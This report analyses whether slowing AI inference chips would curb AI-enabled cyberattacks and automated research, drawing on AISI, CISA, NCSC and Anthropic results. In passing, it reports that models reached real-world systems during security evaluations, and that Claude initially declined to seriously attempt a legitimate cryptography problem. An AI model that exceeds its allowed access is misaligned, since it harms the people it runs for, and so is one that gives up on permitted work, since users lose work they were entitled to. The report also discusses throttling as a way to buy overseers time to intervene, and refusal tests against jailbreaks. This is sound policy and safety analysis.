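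Anthropic says fast mode increases output speed but doesn't shorten the time until the first token appears, so real agents gain less than 2.5-fold. In the ten-hour task with four hours of waiting, two of prefill and four of decode, fast mode would shorten only decode, from 4 hours to 1.6, and the whole task would take 7.6 hours. The Decoder reports that Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and other urgent work, and standard speed for long autonomous runs. An attacker's agent could be doing either kind of work, depending on whether defenders are already responding.

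The claim that fast mode leaves quality unchanged comes mainly from the companies that sell it. The closest thing to an independent check is Barazandeh and colleagues' comparison of Opus 5.5 at two speeds. It makes a large loss of quality unlikely, but it included only about 160 hard decisions, too few to detect a small loss. It also didn't test dangerous tasks or runs lasting many hours.

Fast mode is also not evidence about speeds below normal. The proposed throttling would make a model several times slower, which could cause time-outs that fast mode does not.

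### When the serving system makes the answers worse

Errors in hardware or the software that runs on it can reduce a model's quality. Anthropic, which runs Claude on chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon, described three such cases in September 2025, after users had complained for weeks that its models had gotten worse.

The first was a routing error that sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for contexts of up to a million tokens. In the worst hour, this affected 16% of the model's requests. In the second, a faulty setting on servers with Google's chips sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Users who asked a question in English might see a few Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

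The third bug was in the step that picks out the most probable next tokens. The servers used an approximate method to save time, but an error in the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) sometimes made this method drop the most probable token. The bug was hard to find because it appeared only with certain batch sizes and settings. Anthropic's engineers switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

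None of these faults came from slowness. The servers returned wrong results at normal speed, and a slower method fixed the third fault. Anthropic also said it never lowers a model's quality because of high demand or server load.

Slower hardware could still lead to such errors indirectly. An operator with throttled chips has more reason to use approximate methods, compress the model or move it to unfamiliar chips, and each change can introduce faults. A throttle might then reduce what the model can do even on tasks with no deadline, but only until the operator finds and fixes the fault.

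If a model does worse on one system than on another, a tester can find out why by repeating the task on the worse system with the same number of tokens and no time limit. If the score recovers, the system was only slow, but if it stays low over many runs, the system is computing something different. This check matters when evaluating dangerous capabilities, because a model that fails to build an exploit on a faulty server may succeed on a working one.

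## What attacks and security tests show about time limits on dangerous tasks

An attacker's deadline can come from a security team that disconnects a machine, a software maker that releases a patch, or a rival who publishes the same discovery first. Attacks and security tests from 2025 and 2026 give approximate times for some dangerous tasks, ranging from minutes to weeks.

### Tasks with no one waiting

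Breaking a cipher involves less time pressure than almost any other dangerous task. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, an undeployed digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

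On chips eight times slower, the same work would take at most 480 hours, or 20 days. It would actually take less, because the agents also ran mathematical software that a throttled AI chip would not slow. If that software took up 40% of the 60 hours, the total would be 13 days. HAWK had already survived two years of expert review, so a delay of two or three weeks would hardly have mattered. The cost might matter more. If every token became eight times as expensive, the bill would approach $800,000, which is more than most criminals could afford but within a government's means.

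Using the attack is a separate step from developing it. A cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), reports that the attack code runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK. The code is an ordinary program, so throttling AI chips would not slow it down.

Searching for unknown software flaws also has no fixed deadline, and attackers have good reasons to pay for a long search. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) points out that attackers can usually tell at once whether an exploit has worked, and might find even very large amounts of computation worth the money. An exploit for an unknown browser flaw can cost between a few hundred thousand and several million dollars, according to Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*. At such prices, more expensive tokens would not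 deter many sellers.

But somebody else may find and fix the flaw first, and AI is making this more likely. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026) quotes the head of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in one month.

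Suppose a flaw has a 1% chance of being repaired on any given day. The chance that it is still open at the end of an attacker's search is 98% if the search takes two and a half days and 82% if it takes 20 days. An eightfold slowdown would therefore lower that chance by about 16 percentage points, even though no one could know the search's deadline in advance.

### When people take longer than the model

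In some projects, the model's work takes much less time than the human work that follows. Mythos Preview also improved the best known attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. The model needed about a week, and two Anthropic researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct.

If the checking takes four weeks, slowing the model eightfold lengthens the whole project from five weeks to twelve, a factor of 2.4. Cryptography specialists would probably have checked the result faster than the two researchers, who were not experts in the field. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because a computer could run it from start to finish.

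Biological weapons are probably a more extreme case, because someone has to carry out the work in a laboratory. If a project needed one day of the model's time and twelve weeks of laboratory work, an eightfold slowdown of the model would lengthen it from 85 days to 92, or by 8%. These numbers are invented, and the proportions in a real project could be quite different. The AES result supports the claim about biological weapons only by analogy.

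Long laboratory work also affects which model the operator would choose. If a wrong answer wastes a three-week experiment, waiting eight hours for a strong model's answer is better than taking a weak model's answer after one hour. Operators of slowed chips would almost always wait for such work, so the slowdown would not leave them with worse advice.

### A hardened network without defenders

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test so far. The test is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help. The table combines figures from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*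 (2026). Its last column assumes the model was computing the whole time, so those figures are upper limits.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost | Median time on chips eight times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | 5.1 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 | 14.2 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra took 2.8 times as long as its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and still succeeded in every run that it completed. The network did not get harder to attack while it worked, so being slower did not make it fail. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the models' ability mattered far more than their speed in this test. A newer model can also make up for slower chips. GPT-6.2 Astra on chips 2.8 times slower would have been about as fast as GPT-6 Astra on normal chips.

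The test is weak evidence about the value of speed in a real attack. According to Zorz, the network's computers ran automated protection software, but the network had no security team, and neither people nor AI systems responded to the intrusion. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, which may have shortened the runs. AISI's earlier simulated networks, such as *The Last Ones*, had even less protection. AISI notes that they also lacked defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alarms.

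Slow hardware could have misled the evaluators. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, which is at most 96 hours. If the model spent nearly all of each run computing, the median run would have taken about 123 hours on chips eight times slower, so at least half of the runs would not have finished in time. A token limit could have had a similar effect, since the median run used 73.1 million tokens, more than the 50 million AISI allowed on its narrow cyber tasks.

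### When defenders respond

A security team can give an attacker a deadline of minutes. In August 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published the results of realistic attacks that its red team had staged to test the defences of two organisations that run critical infrastructure. The red team attacked both organisations at the same time with nearly identical methods, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026).

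IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes security tests at two organisations. At a water utility, staff caught the red team's first malicious program and took the affected machines off the network after 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At a government services body, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones and nobody responded. The red team read the security team's email there to check whether anyone had noticed.

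An attack on a defended network succeeds only if the attacker reaches the goal before the defenders act. For an AI agent on slowed hardware, this condition is:

**s × M + W < R**

Here M is the model's computing time at normal speed, s is the slowdown factor, W is the time the agent spends waiting for tools, networks and people, and R is the defenders' response time. M, W and R all start at the first action the defenders can notice, so an attacker can prepare at any speed beforehand.

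A slowdown changes the outcome only if R is longer than M + W but no longer than s × M + W. The next table uses CISA's response times to apply this condition to an invented attack with four minutes of computing and five minutes of waiting.

| Defenders' response | Normal chip (attack takes 9 minutes) | Eight times slower (attack takes 37 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 minutes | stopped | stopped |
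| After 10 minutes | succeeds | stopped |
| After 20 minutes | succeeds | stopped |
| Never | succeeds | succeeds |

A slowdown smaller than eightfold can also stop the attack, which fails once s reaches (R − W) ÷ M. That threshold is 1.25 for the 10-minute response and 3.75 for the 20-minute one.

CISA's times describe defenders facing a human red team, and the same staff might not react as quickly to an AI agent. The times also apply only to the first step. After the utility stopped the intrusion, CISA resumed the test as if an attacker had already gained access. According to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*, CISA then took full control of the utility's network as well. A team that reacts to one kind of alarm within minutes may not notice the next step at all, in which case R is effectively infinite.

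Much of an attack is spent waiting. As *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) points out, files leave a network no faster than its connection allows, and a disk encrypts at the same speed regardless of who gives the command. Attackers also often move slowly on purpose to avoid setting off alarms. A slower chip would hinder such an attacker little, if at all.

Whether a longer attack is easier to catch depends on whether the risk of detection grows with time or with the number of actions. Suppose an agent at normal speed has a 90% chance of staying unnoticed. If every hour inside the network carries the same risk, staying eight times as long cuts that chance to 43% (0.9^8). If every action carries the same risk, the chance remains 90%, because the slowed agent takes the same actions. Real monitoring systems respond to both time and actions, so the chance probably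 lies between these two figures.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* also models the chance of at least one breach and finds that it depends strongly on the relative speed of attack and defence. If defenders lose part of their speed advantage, they have to add layers of defence in proportion. The paper also lists ways to slow an intruder, such as requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting the speed of file transfers and locking accounts. Because these measures don't depend on the intruder's hardware, they also work against an attacker who owns unthrottled chips.

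### What AI adds to attacks so far

If AI mostly made attackers faster, slowing it down would remove most of its benefit to them. The NCSC comes close to describing AI this way in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), where it expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups without fundamentally changing their goals.

In November 2026, the UK's cyber agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the agency found that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. It also found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack.

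This is the best evidence from real incidents that speed is a large part of the danger. In the same post, the NCSC attributes the lower costs largely to free hacking software used with either cheap open models or commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. Throttling inference in large data centres could slow only the resellers' customers, and only if the provider identified them.

Once a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack systems that haven't installed it. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC now wants organisations to install patches within hours. If an AI agent needs 12 hours to build a working exploit, or four days on slowed hardware, the slowdown protects organisations that install the patch between 12 hours and four days after its release. Those that install it sooner are safe even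 without the slowdown, and those that take longer are still exposed.

### Attackers and defenders on the same slow chips

Throttling all AI chips would slow defenders' models as well as attackers'. Whether this leaves defenders better or worse off depends partly on how much each side gains from extra computation.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared security agents at fixed levels of cost. The agents tried to solve hacking challenges from the benchmark Cybench as attackers, and investigated recorded incidents in a data set from the software company Splunk as defenders. The paper reports that results scaled differently on the two tasks, and that attack results improved with more test-time compute, as in AISI's cyber tests.

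The delay that slower chips cause defenders depends on how much of their time goes to model computation. Kassianik and colleagues count tool calls and searches of security logs as part of an agent's cost, and slower AI chips do not lengthen a log search. Getting human approval and installing repairs also take time that does not depend on AI chips. If model computation takes up 90% of an attacker's time but only 10% of a defender's, an eightfold slowdown in that computation makes the attack take 7.3 times as long and the defence 1.7 times as long.

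Defenders may now depend less on AI than attackers do. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, warned in September 2026 that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). If he is right, a general slowdown would hurt defenders less than attackers, at least until defenders catch up.

But some defensive work already depends heavily on fast models. After an incident in which AI agents carried out many thousands of actions, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used a language model to reconstruct it. According to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), this took hours instead of days. If the model was computing for three of those hours, an eightfold slowdown would turn them into a full day and eliminate most of the time saved.

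Defenders can also have fixed deadlines. In a two-week sprint, AISI used frontier models to look for security mistakes in a test version of its own research platform, and fixed several real problems. With the same number of chips running at one eighth of the speed, the models could have done only an eighth as much computation in that time. Defenders who need to react quickly could switch to a smaller model, an option that *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) mentions for security work.

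No controlled study has yet compared the speeds of attackers and defenders, as *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* points out, so it is uncertain which side an equal slowdown would favour. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes a suitable test, in which agents attacked and defended the same targets at the same time, under time pressure, and the defenders had to keep their services running. Researchers could repeat the test with one or both sides on throttled chips.

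An older theoretical result suggests that the effect of slower chips would vary between organisations. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that further investment in security tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little, and the defender when both invest a lot. If slower chips act like a cut in investment on both sides, they would help poorly defended organisations and harm well-defended ones, though an organisation with no defence at all would gain only a delay.

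### Automated AI research

A company that automates its AI research has no defender working against it, but speed still matters if it is racing its competitors. Total throughput determines how many ideas its agents can test in a month, while serial speed determines how quickly one agent can learn from a result and decide what to try next.

The attack on AES, an example of automated research in a different field, shows how much of such work can run in parallel. Mythos Preview wrote about a billion output tokens in roughly a week, or about 1,650 per second. At 50 tokens per second per agent, that equals the output of 33 agents writing continuously. An operator with more chips could have made up for much of a slowdown by running more agents.

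Extra agents can do more than increase output. During the work on HAWK, one agent dismissed the decisive idea as infeasible, and a second agent found a way to use it. But some of the work had to happen in order. In the session that produced the key idea for the AES attack, Claude began by reviewing earlier agents' findings and the criticism of them. Running more copies at once would not have removed the need to wait for those findings.

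AI research also involves long training runs and other experiments, during which an agent may have little to compute, so a slowdown has less effect. In OpenAI's example of its speed threshold, a model completes in four weeks what took about 20 weeks in 2024. If the agents' own computing took up only 10% of the four weeks, an eightfold slowdown would extend the total to 6.8 weeks. The model would no longer meet the threshold, but progress would still be almost three times as fast as in 2024. This calculation assumes that the throttle does not slow the experiments, although they often run on the same kinds of chip.

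Speed is of little use if a model cannot do the research. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Fable 2%. Slower chips would have made little difference to these results, and there is no sign that faster ones would have helped either model find a method as good as the human one.

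Hacking competitions show a similar difference between speed and ability. Pogorelec's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that on the training platform Hack The Box, teams that used AI solved challenges faster, but the best human team solved more of them. Slowing the AI would have reduced those teams' speed advantage without changing which challenges were too hard for them.

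Sometimes a model's low expectations hold it back, rather than its speed or ability. Claude at first would not seriously attempt the AES problem because it considered an improvement impossible. A researcher told it in a few sentences that models tend to give up too early on such problems, and Claude then rewrote its instructions to search for new ideas. Spending more tokens in the original way might never have had the same effect.

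### Time and cost in the danger thresholds

Whether a slowdown would move a model below a company's danger threshold depends on how the threshold is worded. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity has no limit on time or cost, so the company could not avoid that rating by running a model on throttled chips. Constantin reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating and that AISI said its own results supported the rating. On chips eight times slower, the median run on Zero Energy would take about five days and cost roughly $1,340.

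OpenAI's safeguards for Astra do not depend on speed either. *Path to Astra* describes training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring high-risk accounts more closely. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Running the models on slower chips should not change these percentages.

Thresholds for AI research are more sensitive to hardware. To meet one of Google's thresholds, a model must be able to automate a team's work at roughly comparable total cost. If throttling made each token eight times as expensive, a model could drop below that threshold without losing any ability, then rise above it again as soon as someone removed the throttle. A company that relied on throttling to stay below the threshold would have to show that the throttle was hard to remove, even for someone who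 had stolen the model's weights.

### Does a slowdown give people time to step in?

Ma and Forzani's case for throttling rests largely on the time it gives people to investigate. The extra time is easy to calculate:

**extra time = (s − 1) × M**

An eightfold slowdown would add as much as 108 hours to the median Zero Energy run and 28 minutes to the invented attack with four minutes of computing. People therefore gain the most time on long tasks, which already gave them hours to react, and the least on the fastest attacks. Still, 28 extra minutes would be enough for a team like the water utility's. An attacker who expects a throttle can reduce the extra time by writing programs in advance, so that the model has little left to compute once the alarm goes off.

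A slower attack gives defenders more time only if they notice it. In the Princeton simulation, a throttle takes effect within microseconds, so nearly all of the delay before an emergency slowdown would come from detecting the problem and deciding how to respond. The attack at the government services body went unnoticed, and it probably would have even at one eighth of the speed.

Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. Slower chips would have given the evaluators longer to intervene if a person or program was watching the run and could stop it.

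A slowdown may be more useful where people can respond to results but have too many to handle. Anthropic says security staff already struggle to check and repair all the flaws that language models find, and predicts the same for academic cryptography. If a model produces one result like the AES attack every week and a team needs four weeks to check each one, the backlog grows by three results every four weeks. At one eighth of the speed, a new result arrives every eight weeks, and the team can keep up.

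But the same slowdown would delay finding and fixing flaws, which the NCSC's head says AI has made faster than ever. According to Martin, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation in early November 2026. Slowing everyone's models at that point would therefore have delayed repairs more certainly than attacks. This objection weakened three weeks later, when the NCSC reported an increase in AI-assisted attacks.
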